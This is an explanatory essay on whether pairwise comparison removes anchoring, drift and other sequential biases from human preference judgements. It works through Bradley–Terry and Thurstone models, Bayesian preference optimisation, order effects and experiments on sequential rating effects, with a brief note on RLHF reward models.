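# Anchoring and drift in human preference judgements, and whether pairwise comparison removes them

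## Why optimisation systems ask people to compare instead of rate

When people judge many items in a row, such as photographs, essays or a chatbot's answers, the early items influence how they judge later ones, and their standard can shift during an hour's work or over several months. Both effects matter for software that treats these judgements as measurements of what people like. Many designers of such software ask people which of two items they prefer instead of asking for a rating, partly because they believe that comparisons avoid both effects.

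An artist wants a computer-generated metal surface to look right, and a program varies its gloss, colour and darkness over twenty rounds. In one procedure, the artist sees one version per round and gives it a *rating*, a judgement of one item on a scale, here from 1 to 10. The first version is mediocre, and the artist, with nothing to compare it to, gives it a 6. The second is slightly worse and gets a 5, and the third is clearly better and gets an 8. Both later ratings depend on the first, and might have been a 3 and a 6 if the artist had started with a 4. *Anchoring* is this influence of an earlier value, item or answer on a later judgement. By round fifteen the artist has seen several handsome surfaces, and if the program shows the third version again, it may get only a 6. This is an example of *drift*, a gradual change over time in how a person judges the same item.

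In the other procedure, the artist sees two versions in each round and clicks on the better one. This is a *pairwise comparison*, a judgement of which of two items a person prefers, without a numerical rating. There is no opening 6 to anchor later answers, and an artist who has grown stricter is presumably stricter about both images. The drawback is that a click shows which image the artist prefers but not by how much.

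### The claim and the works behind it

Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010) argue for comparison over rating in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*. Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the best setting of something when each trial takes a lot of time, money or effort, as asking a person does. They write that numerical ratings of images or animations have built-in problems: scales differ from user to user, one user's scale drifts over time, and early experiences dominate it (anchoring). People "do excel at comparing options", however, so a program that asks only for preferences should get more robust answers with less mental effort from the user. An earlier version of the passage, in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007), mentions drift but not anchoring.

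The citations support this less than a reader might expect from how many there are. For drift and anchoring, the tutorial cites two books without page numbers. One is Siegel and Castellan's *Nonparametric Statistics for the Behavioral Sciences* (1988), a handbook of statistical tests. Savage (1957), reviewing the first edition, described chapters that explain each test's intuitive appeal, give the distribution of its test statistic and work through examples. Such a handbook teaches researchers how to analyse data, so it is an unlikely source of an experiment on raters whose scale shifts. The other is *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993) by Payne, Bettman and Johnson, and the tutorial does not specify which of its findings bears on anchoring.

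The tutorial cites Kendall's *Rank Correlation Methods* (1975) to support its claim that comparing takes less mental effort than rating. The book covers rank correlation, tied ranks, tests of significance and paired comparisons, which are methods for handling comparisons people have already made. None of its chapter titles concerns the effort of making them.

The work cited for the claim that people excel at comparing does analyse an experiment. Kingsley's *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments* (2006) uses data from Peterson and Brown's *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison* (1998). In that experiment, 327 Colorado State University students each made 155 hypothetical choices at a computer. Of these, 45 were between two goods, which ranged from a restaurant meal to a wildlife refuge, and 110 were between a good and a sum of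 money. Kingsley counted choices as inconsistent if they created a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The share of inconsistent choices fell as the session went on. The program then repeated all the inconsistent choices and ten consistent ones per student, without telling the students. They reversed 61% of the inconsistent choices and 9% of the consistent ones, so most of the circles look like slips.

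Kingsley also estimated the random noise in a student's valuation of a good. On the fitted curve, its standard deviation falls from about $640 at the first choice to about $330 at the tenth and just under $300 at the last. Kingsley and Brown (2010), in *Preference uncertainty, preference learning, and paired comparison experiments*, also concluded that people discriminate better with practice.

This is decent evidence that people can compare consistently, but it cannot show that they compare better than they rate, because no student rated anything. A more important limit for drift is that Kingsley assumes the average value of each good stays fixed through the session and only the noise around it changes. If the students had slowly come to value the wildlife refuge more over 155 choices, the model could not have represented that change.

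Brochu and colleagues also argue for comparison from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky propose that people value outcomes by their distance from a reference point. Brochu and colleagues take this as a sign that human perception is tuned to differences. That is fair, but the theory also gives a reason to doubt their argument, because the reference point could plausibly be an item the person saw five minutes ago.

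The first half of the claim, that rating scales are unstable, has better support. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, report that even after careful training, the scale can differ substantially between participants, and for the same participant from day to day. Their example is LIVE, a widely used collection of images with quality ratings. Its ratings came from seven sessions, each with a single type of distortion such as blur or noise, which produced seven scales that did not match. It took eight further experiments, in which people rated some of the images again, to align the scores. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend pairwise comparisons because they avoid this calibration, and cite other work that found comparisons more sensitive and quicker to make.

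*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) asked professional designers and developers to choose between websites that competing AI tools had built. It justifies this format by repeating the claim that anchoring and differing readings of the scale make designers disagree, but cites no study for it. Its 4,075 votes include no ratings to compare with the choices. It does cite a reliability of 0.95 to 0.97 for rankings from earlier comparison exercises in educational assessment, but high reliability means that a ranking is repeatable, and a bias shared by all the judges would not make it less so.

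### How preference-based optimisation works

Comparing every possible pair is seldom practical. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931), Thurstone, the psychologist who founded the modern theory of comparison, called paired comparison the ideal form of its kind but also one of the most laborious methods available. Twenty items make 190 pairs. The artist has patience for perhaps twenty clicks, but the sliders allow an unlimited number of surfaces.

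*Preference-based optimisation* searches for the option a person likes best, using the person's earlier comparisons to choose each new query. The program shows the artist two surfaces and records which one the artist chooses. It then updates its estimate of each surface's *latent utility*, the unobserved value of an item to a person, inferred from ratings or choices. The method assumes that similar settings look about equally good, so the program can also estimate the utility of surfaces the artist has never seen. The program represents this assumption with a Gaussian process over the settings, which is a probability distribution over whole curves in which nearby points have similar heights. This gives each setting a best guess of its utility and a margin of uncertainty, and the program uses both to pick the next pair.

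An example in the 2010 tutorial has one slider that runs from 0 to 1 and five recorded choices. The user preferred 0.2 to 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6, and also preferred 0.35 to 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.7. The program uses these answers to draw a curve of the user's preference over the whole range. No answer connects 0.8 with 0.2, even indirectly, so their relative heights come from the program's assumption that the curve is smooth.

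Brochu and colleagues pick the next pair using a score called expected improvement, which estimates how much a setting might gain over the *incumbent*, the best option found so far. The score is high where the best guess of a setting's value is high or the uncertainty is large. The program is not designed to learn the whole curve, because the artist does not need a precise ranking of the surfaces that look bad. Many optimisers, including the one in the tutorial's small user study, also show the incumbent in each new pair, so the artist may see the same image for many rounds in a row.

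Brochu and colleagues tested the 2007 version on artificial curves with a known peak, against a rival method that always asked where uncertainty was greatest. With two sliders, their method was closer to the peak after 20 queries than the rival was after 50. With six sliders, neither method did well. A simulated user answered every query by picking the higher of the two points. That is a reasonable test of the search, but the simulated user had no memory of earlier pairs and no standard that could shift, so neither anchoring nor drift could appear.

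The program also treats the artist's taste as fixed. It fits a single curve to all the answers and gives a click from round one the same weight as a click from round twenty. If the artist's taste changes halfway through, the program blends the old taste with the new. Brochu and colleagues listed time-varying models among the extensions that the field still needed. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a broader family of models, which also covers people who cannot tell two close options apart and people with several conflicting utilities.

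### From choices to utilities

The program needs a rule for turning clicks into utilities. Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgement is one. He worked from experiments in which people judged, for instance, which of two objects was heavier, and made more mistakes the closer the weights were. In his account, a person's impression of an object varies from one judgement to the next, following a bell curve around a fixed value, and the person picks whichever object gives the stronger impression. If the comparison is repeated, their choice will often change when the two values are nearly equal, but hardly ever when they are very different.

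The *Bradley–Terry model*, from 1952, keeps this idea and replaces the bell curve with a logistic function, which is easier to compute. If *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> are the latent utilities of two items, the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Suppose surface A has a utility of 1.2 and surface B a utility of 0.2. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the artist should pick A in roughly 73 of 100 showings. The chance of picking A is 50% when the utilities are equal and about 95% when A's is higher by 3. Agresti (1992) gives the model in an equivalent form, in which the logarithm of the odds of preferring A equals the difference in utility. This form can be used to estimate the difference from counts. If someone picks A 73 times out of 100, the estimated difference is about 1. The theoretical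 case for comparison depends on the fact that the formula uses only the difference in utility.

For the same gap of 1, Thurstone's rule gives about 76% if each impression has a standard deviation of 1. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk call the differences between the models minor and the choice a matter of preference. Brochu and colleagues used Thurstone's rule and noted that the logistic one would work as well. Both rules have long been used outside computing. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* names food technology as a leading field of application, and Agresti mentions a 1950s experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon.

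Both rules allow for error, but in their usual form they treat the error in each choice as an independent random draw around a fixed utility. Such errors average out over enough choices, but anchoring and drift push many answers the same way, so collecting more answers of the same kind does not remove their effect.

The largest use of comparisons today is probably in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from human judgements, usually comparisons. For a language model, workers read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the scores usually take the place of the utilities in the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Jung and colleagues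 cite 2017 work by Christiano and others as an example. Unlike the artist's session, RLHF pools the choices of many workers, often over weeks or months, into one reward, and any bias those workers share passes into a model that other people use.

Whether comparison protects either system depends on why judgements move. The artist gave the third surface an 8 in round three and a 6 in round fifteen. Perhaps the artist likes it exactly as much as before but has become a harsher marker, in which case a choice between this surface and any other should come out as it would have in round three. Or perhaps seeing a dozen shiny surfaces has given the artist a taste for dull ones, and the third surface would now lose to an image it would have beaten earlier. The two marks alone are not enough to tell which happened. Does comparison remove bias in how people use a scale, and does it remove change in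 the preferences themselves?

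## What a comparison cancels in theory and what it leaves in

A simple equation separates a change in how the artist uses the scale from a change in what the artist likes. Write the rating of surface *x* at time *t* as

$$r_t(x) = a(t) + b(t)\,u(x)$$

Here *u*(*x*) is the latent utility of the surface, *a*(*t*) is the level of the scale, and *b*(*t*) is its stretch, the number of points per unit of utility. If the artist becomes stricter about everything, *a*(*t*) falls. If the artist starts by rating every surface between 5 and 7 and later uses the full range, *b*(*t*) rises. If the first rating is a 6 that should have been a 4, it acts as an anchor and raises *a*(*t*) for the ratings that follow.

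Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, list this scale-and-shift model among the usual ways of correcting reviewers' scores, but warn that people's scoring habits are often more complicated. They discuss several reviewers, each with a different scale and shift, but the same algebra works for one artist whose scale and shift differ by time of day.

### The level of the scale

Suppose surface A has a utility of 6 and surface B a utility of 5. At the start *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so the artist gives B a 5. During the next hour the level of the scale falls by 2, and the artist then gives A a 4. The ratings put B ahead by one point, although A is better by one. If the program instead shows both surfaces late in the session, side by side, A is worth 4 on the lowered scale and B is worth 3, so A comes out ahead. In symbols,

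$$r_t(A) - r_t(B) = b(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

A comparison cancels the level *a*(*t*) whatever its value, so nobody has to estimate it. Ratings alone don't remove it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which analyses scores that raters gave to successive batches of sessions, points out that if all the raters' standards drift together, the scores look exactly as if the quality of the sessions had changed.

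Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, model a thumbs-up as a comparison between an item and an invisible threshold, which gives another way to see why the level cancels. The chance of a thumbs-up depends on how far the item's utility lies above the threshold, just as a choice between two items depends on the gap between their utilities. When the artist's scale drops by 2, the threshold in effect rises by 2. A pairwise comparison replaces that moving threshold with a second item. This account assumes that ratings and choices reflect the same underlying utility. Goldberger and Rudi cite 2020 work in which one set of utilities fitted both kinds of human answer well, provided the model gave each kind its own amount of noise.

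The cancellation works only if the artist judges both surfaces at the same moment. If the artist compares the surface on the screen with a verdict remembered from half an hour ago, the two judgements may use different levels, and the difference between those levels stays in the answer. Memory can also add contraction bias, which shifts a remembered item towards the average of earlier items.

Removing the level also discards information. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) explains that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. In its main example, 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities in pairs. The fitted model gives London 0.98, Paris 0.56 and Stockholm 0. Stockholm is at zero only because the model needs a fixed reference point, and it would be at zero even if every student had longed to go there.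 For the same reason, clicks cannot reveal a change in the artist's acceptance threshold, the quality an item must reach before a person calls it good enough. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to find the best surface, because raising or lowering all the utilities together doesn't change which one is highest.

Comparison also discards the size of the difference, and Wang and Shah show that size can be useful even on an unreliable scale. Suppose A is the better surface, and the program tosses a coin to decide which surface the artist rates early and which late. If A comes first, the artist gives A a 6 and B a 3. If B comes first, the artist gives B a 5 and A a 4. Always choosing the higher-rated surface is right half the time, no better than guessing. But the misleading gap is one point and the correct gap is three, so giving larger gaps more weight improves the result. With one of the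 formulas that Wang and Shah suggest, the program chooses the higher-rated surface 87.5% of the time when the gap is 3 and 75% of the time when it is 1. It then chooses A in about 56% of cases, without using any information about the drift.

Wang and Shah prove that a randomised rule of this kind beats guessing for any scale on which better items get higher scores, and that no deterministic rule can guarantee this. Such ratings therefore carry information beyond their order, contrary to common belief. This is a weak argument against comparison in the artist's case, though. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one late click would favour A 73% of the time even allowing for error, whereas the 56% assumes ratings without random noise. Wang and Shah also limit their claim to careful work such as peer review. People who rush through small online tasks may give ratings that contradict their own rankings.

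### The stretch of the scale

Stretching the scale by a positive factor cannot reverse the order of two surfaces. An uneven scale, in which the step from 5 to 6 means more than the step from 8 to 9, cannot reverse it either, as long as better surfaces always get higher values. But stretching the scale can change how consistently the artist chooses.

This depends on where the noise comes in. If *b*(*t*) is only a habit of assigning numbers, it should not affect a click, which involves no numbers. But perhaps the artist's impressions themselves flatten with tiredness, while the random error in each judgement stays as large as before. The chance of choosing A is then

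$$P_t(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(t)\,(u_A - u_B)}}$$

If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, the artist picks A 62% of the time when *b* is 0.5, 73% when it is 1 and 88% when it is 2. The artist likes A and B the same amount in all three cases, but the choices become less random as *b* rises.

An analyst cannot tell from the clicks alone whether the artist sees a large difference unreliably or a small one reliably. Goldberger and Rudi show that multiplying every utility by a constant and dividing the judge's precision by the same constant leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix either the scale of the utilities or the precision. In *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison*, Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues (2021) design a program for tuning hearing aids. They set the noise to 1 and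 let a parameter for the user's sensitivity account for the rest.

That convention is harmless while the noise is constant. But if *b*(*t*) halves mid-session, a program with one fixed noise level will infer that the later surfaces are closer together in utility than they are. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) tested the effect of a wrong noise level on randomly generated comparisons. When the model estimated the noise level along with the utilities, the errors in the utilities shrank towards zero with more queries. When the model used a wrong fixed value, the errors depended heavily on which value it was. The test did not include noise that changes over time. A wrong noise level should matter less for finding the best surface than for measuring how much better it is, because the order of the surfaces stays the same.

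In RLHF, the level and stretch can differ between workers as well as over time. Each worker's level cancels within that worker's comparisons, but workers with a small stretch give more random answers.

### A bias that belongs to one item

So far everything that changed applied to both surfaces equally. Now let *d*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) be a gain or loss that surface *x* has at time *t*, on top of its usual utility:

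$$r_t(A) - r_t(B) = b(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B) + d_t(A) - d_t(B)\,]$$

The two extra terms cancel only if they are equal. Suppose the artist has just seen a dazzling surface. If it makes the next two surfaces look worse by the same amount, comparing them removes this contrast effect. If the first surface was dazzling because of its gloss, and makes only the glossier of the next two look dull, the effect remains.

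The incumbent is likely to carry such a term because the artist has chosen it before. *Choice-induced preference change* is a rise in liking for a chosen item, or a fall for a rejected one, caused by the choice itself. Suppose the incumbent has a utility of 6 and a challenger has 6.5. The Bradley–Terry model gives the challenger a 62% chance of winning. If we assume, for illustration, that having been chosen adds 1 to the incumbent, it is judged as if its utility were 7, and the challenger's chance falls to 38%. Comparison doesn't remove this error, which would also appear in ratings, as a 7 for the incumbent and a 6.5 for the challenger.

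Keeping the incumbent is right if the artist will go on liking it more. But if the extra liking is gone by the next morning, the artist has ended up with a surface half a unit worse than one the program offered.

In a loop that shows the incumbent every round, the error repeats because the temporary gain is always on the incumbent's side. A challenger that is better by 0.5 wins only 38% of the time, however many rounds there are. If A were better than B by 0.5 and each instead had the gain in half of their meetings, the artist would pick A 82% of the time when A had the gain and 38% when B had it, or about 60% overall. The program would then underestimate the difference slightly but get the order right.

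More answers then narrow the program's estimate around the wrong value. If every challenger has a utility of 6.5, twenty answers give an estimate centred on the incumbent being 0.5 better, with a standard error of about 0.46. Two thousand answers would reduce the standard error to about 0.05 without moving the centre.

The damage also depends on how a surface becomes the incumbent. In the user study by Brochu and colleagues, the incumbent is the image with the highest estimated utility among those already shown, so it can lose a comparison and remain the incumbent. In the procedure of Ignatenko and colleagues, the winner of each round becomes the reference for the next. A challenger that wins by chance replaces the reference at once, but presumably also gains the advantage that comes from being chosen. In this procedure, the bias favours whichever option is currently the reference, so it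 slows the search without favouring one option permanently.

### The assumptions in the tutorial's model

The 2010 tutorial combines Thurstone's rule with a Gaussian process. Let *r*<sub>i</sub> be the surface that the artist chose in the *i*-th of *M* pairs, and *c*<sub>i</sub> the one that the artist rejected. The program looks for a utility function *f* over all possible settings, and the probability of each candidate function given the recorded choices *D* is

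$$P(f \mid D) \;\propto\; P(f)\,\prod_{i=1}^{M} \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(r_i) - f(c_i)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

In this probit model, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. The noise in each impression has standard deviation σ, and the factor √2 appears because both impressions are noisy. Multiplying the probabilities for all *M* pairs gives the *likelihood*, the probability of the recorded choices if *f* were the artist's true utility function.

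The remaining factor, *P*(*f*), is the Gaussian process prior, which favours smooth functions before any answers come in. The simplest version in the tutorial sets the correlation between the utilities of two settings to exp(−½*d*²), where *d* is the distance between them. The correlation is 0.995 at a distance of 0.1 and about 0.01 at a distance of 3. An answer about one surface therefore changes the estimates for its neighbours, and a false gain for the incumbent can spread to similar settings that the artist has never seen.

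The formula rests on two assumptions, although Brochu and colleagues do not state them as such. The first is that the utility function is fixed, so *f* depends on the settings of the surface but not on time. The second is that choices are independent once *f* is known; otherwise, multiplying their probabilities would be incorrect. Choice-induced preference change would violate both, because the click in round three would alter the utility behind the click in round four.

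Cattelan doubts that independence is realistic when one person makes many comparisons. The models she reviews often account for dependence by letting each judge value each item somewhat more or less than the average judge does. This adjustment helps when many judges share one model, but it adds little for a single artist, because a stable personal liking is already part of *f*. It also cannot represent a liking that appears halfway through the session.

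Ignatenko and colleagues suggest that a program that updates its estimates after each answer can follow a changing preference, but the updating rule they define estimates one fixed set of parameters. Applied exactly, such a rule gives the same estimate from the same pairs and answers in any order, so early answers count as much as recent ones.

A fixed model may not recover even the artist's average taste. *Time-evolving psychological processes over repeated decisions* (2019) compares a static model of decision-making with one whose parameters, such as the amount of evidence a person needs before responding, can change from one block of decisions to the next. In about half the cases, the static estimate lay outside the range of the block-by-block estimates. These parameters describe the decision process, not utilities, so the result suggests a risk for preference-based optimisation but does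 not measure it.

### How a changing taste produces cycles

Suppose the artist's taste moves from glossy surfaces to dull ones. On a gloss scale from 0 to 10, surface A is at 9, B at 5 and C at 1. As in the hearing-aid model, the artist has an ideal gloss, and a surface loses one unit of utility for each point it is away from that ideal.

Early in the session the ideal is 9, and the artist prefers A to B. Later the ideal has moved to 6, and the artist prefers B to C. By the end it is 2, and the artist prefers C to A. The gaps in utility are 4, 4 and 6, so under the Bradley–Terry model each answer has a probability of at least 98%. Each answer accurately reports the artist's taste at that moment, but together they form a cycle.

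No fixed utilities can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Cattelan notes that the basic Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two proportions. The best fit to one full cycle gives all three surfaces the same utility, so each choice has a probability of one half. In the tutorial's model, too, the most probable function given only these three answers is flat. These fits therefore don't distinguish an artist who is nearly certain of all three answers from one who cannot tell the surfaces apart and chooses at random.

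The fixed function in the tutorial cannot represent the shift, but a model whose utilities change with time could. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) gives the Elo rating system as a typical example of such a model.

Cycles can arise without a change in taste. Cattelan explains systematic cycles by objects having several aspects. For example, the artist might compare A with B on gloss, but C with A on colour. People also make slips. Repeating all three pairs at the end of the session would help to separate these explanations. If the artist's taste has changed, they should now consistently rank C first, B second and A last. A cycle caused by several aspects should recur, while one caused by a single slip will usually disappear.

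This makes Peterson and Brown's experiment harder to interpret. Students in it reversed most of their inconsistent choices when shown the same options again, and both slips and some changes in preference would produce such reversals. But the students seldom reversed their consistent choices, which suggests that most of their preferences had not changed much.

A lack of cycles doesn't show that the artist's taste stayed the same, either. A cycle can appear only if the program shows the pair that would complete it, such as C against A after A has beaten B and B has beaten C. An optimiser that always pairs the current winner with a new setting seldom brings back a rejected surface, so the artist's taste can change without producing contradictory choices.

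### Order effects

Comparison also introduces a bias that a rating of a single item cannot have. An *order effect* is a tendency to favour an item because it appears first or second, or on the left or right. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, give the example of people who prefer whatever is on the left. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, presents an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977:

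$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = u_A - u_B + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,x$$

Here *x* is 1 if A has the favoured position and −1 if B has it, and α measures the strength of the effect. If α is 0.8 and the two surfaces are equally good, the artist picks the left one about 60% of the time. If A is better by 0.5, the artist picks A 71% of the time when it is on the left and 52% when it is on the right. The average is about 62%, almost the same as the formula gives without an order effect, so showing each surface equally often on each side removes nearly all the bias.

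Some order effects would differ from pair to pair. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a version of the model for sports in which each team has one strength at home and another away. Glickman suggests that strong chess players may make better use of the white pieces than weak players do. In 11,802 decisive games from international tournaments, he found at most a slight increase in White's advantage among stronger players, and called the result less conclusive than his finding on draws. If the order effect for images also depended on their quality, it would change during a session, because an optimiser shows better pairs as it goes on.

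Position matters most in a loop with an incumbent. If the incumbent is always on the left, position adds α/2 to its utility in every round, and the program cannot separate this from a gain due to having been chosen. Randomizing the sides would separate the two effects, but the gain from having been chosen would remain.

The table lists each kind of bias and what happens to it when a person compares two items side by side.

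| Type of bias | Does comparison cancel it? |
|---|---|
| The level of the scale shifts, through drift or an early anchor | Yes, if the person judges both items at the same moment |
| The stretch of the scale changes | The order survives, but choices may look more or less noisy |
| The scale has uneven steps, but better items still score higher | The order survives, but the estimated gaps may be wrong |
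| An earlier item causes assimilation or contrast | Only the part that affects both items equally |
| The incumbent gains from having been chosen | No, and the error repeats if the incumbent appears every round |
| The person's utilities change during the session | No; a model with fixed utilities treats the resulting contradictions as noise |
| The person favours one position | No; comparison introduces this bias, but balancing the positions largely removes it |
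| Memory distorts an item that is no longer in view | No, because the distortion affects only the remembered item |
| The acceptance threshold moves | The choices stay the same, so they cannot reveal the change |

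## Experiments on ratings given one after another

The artist gave the first surface a 6 and the second, slightly worse one a 5. Both the first surface, still fresh in memory, and the number 6 could have influenced that 5, and they may push in opposite directions. A dull first surface could make the second look better, which is *contrast*, a shift away from what came before. The 6 could keep the next answer near 6, which is *assimilation*, a shift towards what came before. In an ordinary session the two are hard to tell apart, because good surfaces usually get high ratings.

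### Separating the previous item from the previous answer

To separate them, an experimenter needs a measure of each item's quality that does not come from the person doing the rating. The usual choice is the average rating from other people. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, used such averages in a regression that follows a 1977 model of loudness judgements by Jesteadt, Luce and Green:

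$$R_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_t + \beta_2 R_{t-1} + \beta_3 S_{t-1} + \varepsilon$$

*R*<sub>t</sub> is the participant's current rating, and *S*<sub>t</sub> is the current item's value according to other people. *R*<sub>t−1</sub> and *S*<sub>t−1</sub> are the same quantities for the previous item. A rating is the sum of the participant's general level (β<sub>0</sub>), contributions from the current item, the previous answer and the previous item, and random error (ε). Assimilation to the previous answer makes β<sub>2</sub> positive, and contrast with the previous item makes β<sub>3</sub> negative.

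In the first experiment, 25 female students in Guangzhou rated the attractiveness of 80 photographs of young white men on a scale from 1 to 8, seeing each face twice in random order. Another 26 people had rated the same faces beforehand. A participant's current rating rose by 0.21 points for each point higher their previous rating was, and fell by 0.23 points for each point more attractive the previous face was. The effect of the previous rating was positive in 24 of the 25 participants, though it varied from about zero to 0.70. The effect of the previous face was negative in all 25.

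Omitting either the previous rating or the previous face's attractiveness from the analysis would have hidden much of their effects, which work in opposite directions. If the previous face is one point more attractive, the participant rates it about 1.09 points higher, and that higher rating raises the next one by 0.23 points. The face's attractiveness itself lowers the next rating by 0.23 points, so an analyst who recorded only attractiveness would find almost no effect. With only the previous rating, the analyst would find that each extra point raises the next rating by about 0.16 points instead of 0.21, because high ratings usually go to attractive faces, and contrast with those faces lowers the next rating.

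The offset disappears when the previous rating is a mistake. If the artist gives a 6 to a surface that deserved a 4, the rating is two points too high but the surface is no better. On these figures, the next rating would be about 0.43 points too high, so only about a fifth of the error carries over.

The separation is imperfect, because *S* measures other people's taste. A participant who finds a face more attractive than most people do will give it a higher rating, and the regression counts this personal liking as part of the previous answer. According to Huang and colleagues, Pegors and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2015 by having participants alternately rate how attractive a face was and how dark its hair was, so that the previous number had nothing to do with attractiveness. The attractiveness ratings still moved towards the previous number and away from the attractiveness of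 the previous face.

### Ringtones, feedback and spoken answers

Huang and colleagues then ran four more experiments to find out where the two effects come from. Standardised coefficients, which measure every variable in standard deviations, make the effects easier to compare. For the faces, they were 0.21 for the previous answer and −0.11 for the previous face.

In the second experiment, 28 women rated how agreeable 40 ringtones were on the same 1–8 scale, hearing a three-second clip of each twice. The coefficients were 0.17 and −0.09, so the pattern extends beyond faces and vision.

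The third experiment added feedback. After each rating, 32 women saw the average rating that other people had given the face. The pull of the previous answer was weaker, at 0.14, and the contrast was −0.07. The abstract claims that feedback eliminated the contrast, but it was still just significant (p = 0.047). The evidence that feedback weakened either effect is also weaker than reported. Huang and colleagues give t-values of 3.28 for the drop in assimilation and 6.26 for the drop in contrast, but their published averages and spreads imply values of about 2 and 1. The first is borderline and the second could easily be chance. In any case, this kind of feedback would be of little use to the artist, because there is no correct answer to show someone about their own taste.

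In the fourth experiment, 28 women said their ratings aloud instead of pressing a key. If assimilation came from a tendency to press the same key again, speaking should weaken it. Assimilation fell from 0.21 to 0.16, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Repeated key presses therefore explain at most a small part of the assimilation.

The fifth experiment is the most informative about anchoring. Another 30 women rated faces and ringtones alternately, again aloud. Their rating of each face shifted toward the number they had just given a ringtone (0.07), and their rating of each ringtone shifted toward the number they had just given a face (0.06). There was no contrast between faces and ringtones, so a pleasant ringtone did not make the next face look plainer. Contrast appeared only between items of the same kind, two places apart, and was clear for ringtones but not for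 faces. The shift between faces and ringtones suggests that part of the assimilation comes from how people use the scale, although a brief good mood would produce the same pattern.

Pairwise comparison cancels a shift in the level of the rating scale, but not a contrast effect that affects the two items unequally.

### When a liked item raises the next one

Chang, Kim and Cho (2017), in *Sequential effects in preference decision*, asked people how much they liked an item rather than how attractive it was. They arranged the pictures in pairs, each with a picture that earlier raters had liked or disliked followed by a neutral one. Each neutral picture appeared twice, once after a liked picture and once after a disliked one, so a participant's two ratings of it could differ only because of the preceding picture or by chance.

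Sixteen students in Seoul rated artistic photographs on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated the neutral photographs 0.14 standard deviations higher after a liked photograph than after a disliked one. The liked and disliked photographs differed by 1 to 1.5 standard deviations, so roughly a tenth of the difference carried over. When another 16 students rated women's faces, the corresponding difference was 0.23 standard deviations. In a third experiment, 16 students said only whether they preferred each photograph. They answered "prefer" 51% of the time after liked photographs and 49% after disliked ones, a statistically significant but tiny difference.

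In these three experiments, the previous answer could have caused the whole effect. The fourth experiment therefore left out the first rating, and another 24 students looked at the first photograph only while watching for a red dot. A patterned image then covered the screen for half a second to clear any afterimage. The students still rated the neutral photographs 0.15 standard deviations higher after liked ones, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048).

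This conflicts with the face experiments in Guangzhou, in which the previous item on its own pushed ratings down. Chang and colleagues explain the conflict by proposing that assimilation requires an earlier item that evoked a preference, whether or not the person rated it, and no need to compare the current item with it. In their account, the feeling evoked by the first photograph then carries over to the second.

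None of the four experiments asked anyone to compare two pictures, so the second condition remains a hypothesis. If it is right, liking for one surface in a pair should not spill over onto the other, because the artist has to compare them. Whether liking spills over from one pair to the next should depend on the procedure. An artist who sees two new surfaces has no need to compare them with the previous pair, so some liking could spill over onto both. If the incumbent stays on the screen, the artist has to compare every newcomer with a surface from the previous round.

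### When assimilation fails

Several studies suggest that assimilation, where a rating moves towards the previous one, depends on how similar the two items seem. In a 2006 experiment by Damisch and colleagues, people who judged two gymnasts moved the second score towards the first if they believed the gymnasts came from the same country, and away from it if they believed the countries were different.

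Kramer, Jones and Sharma (2013), in *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness*, looked for the same dependence using 200 photographs of White and Chinese men and women. White European students rated the faces from 1 to 10, and the researchers correlated each rating with the one before it. In the first experiment, 34 students saw the White and Chinese faces in separate blocks. For White faces, the correlation was higher when the previous face was the same sex, but for Chinese faces, sex made no clear difference. In the second experiment, 32 students saw men and women in separate blocks. The correlation was 0.31 when the previous face was the same race and 0.06, not reliably above zero, when it was another race. In the third, with 29 students, the correlation was 0.38 when both race and sex stayed the same and 0.04 when both changed. Kramer and colleagues conclude that people sort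 faces first by race and then by sex, and that a rating hardly influences the next one when the two faces belong to different categories.

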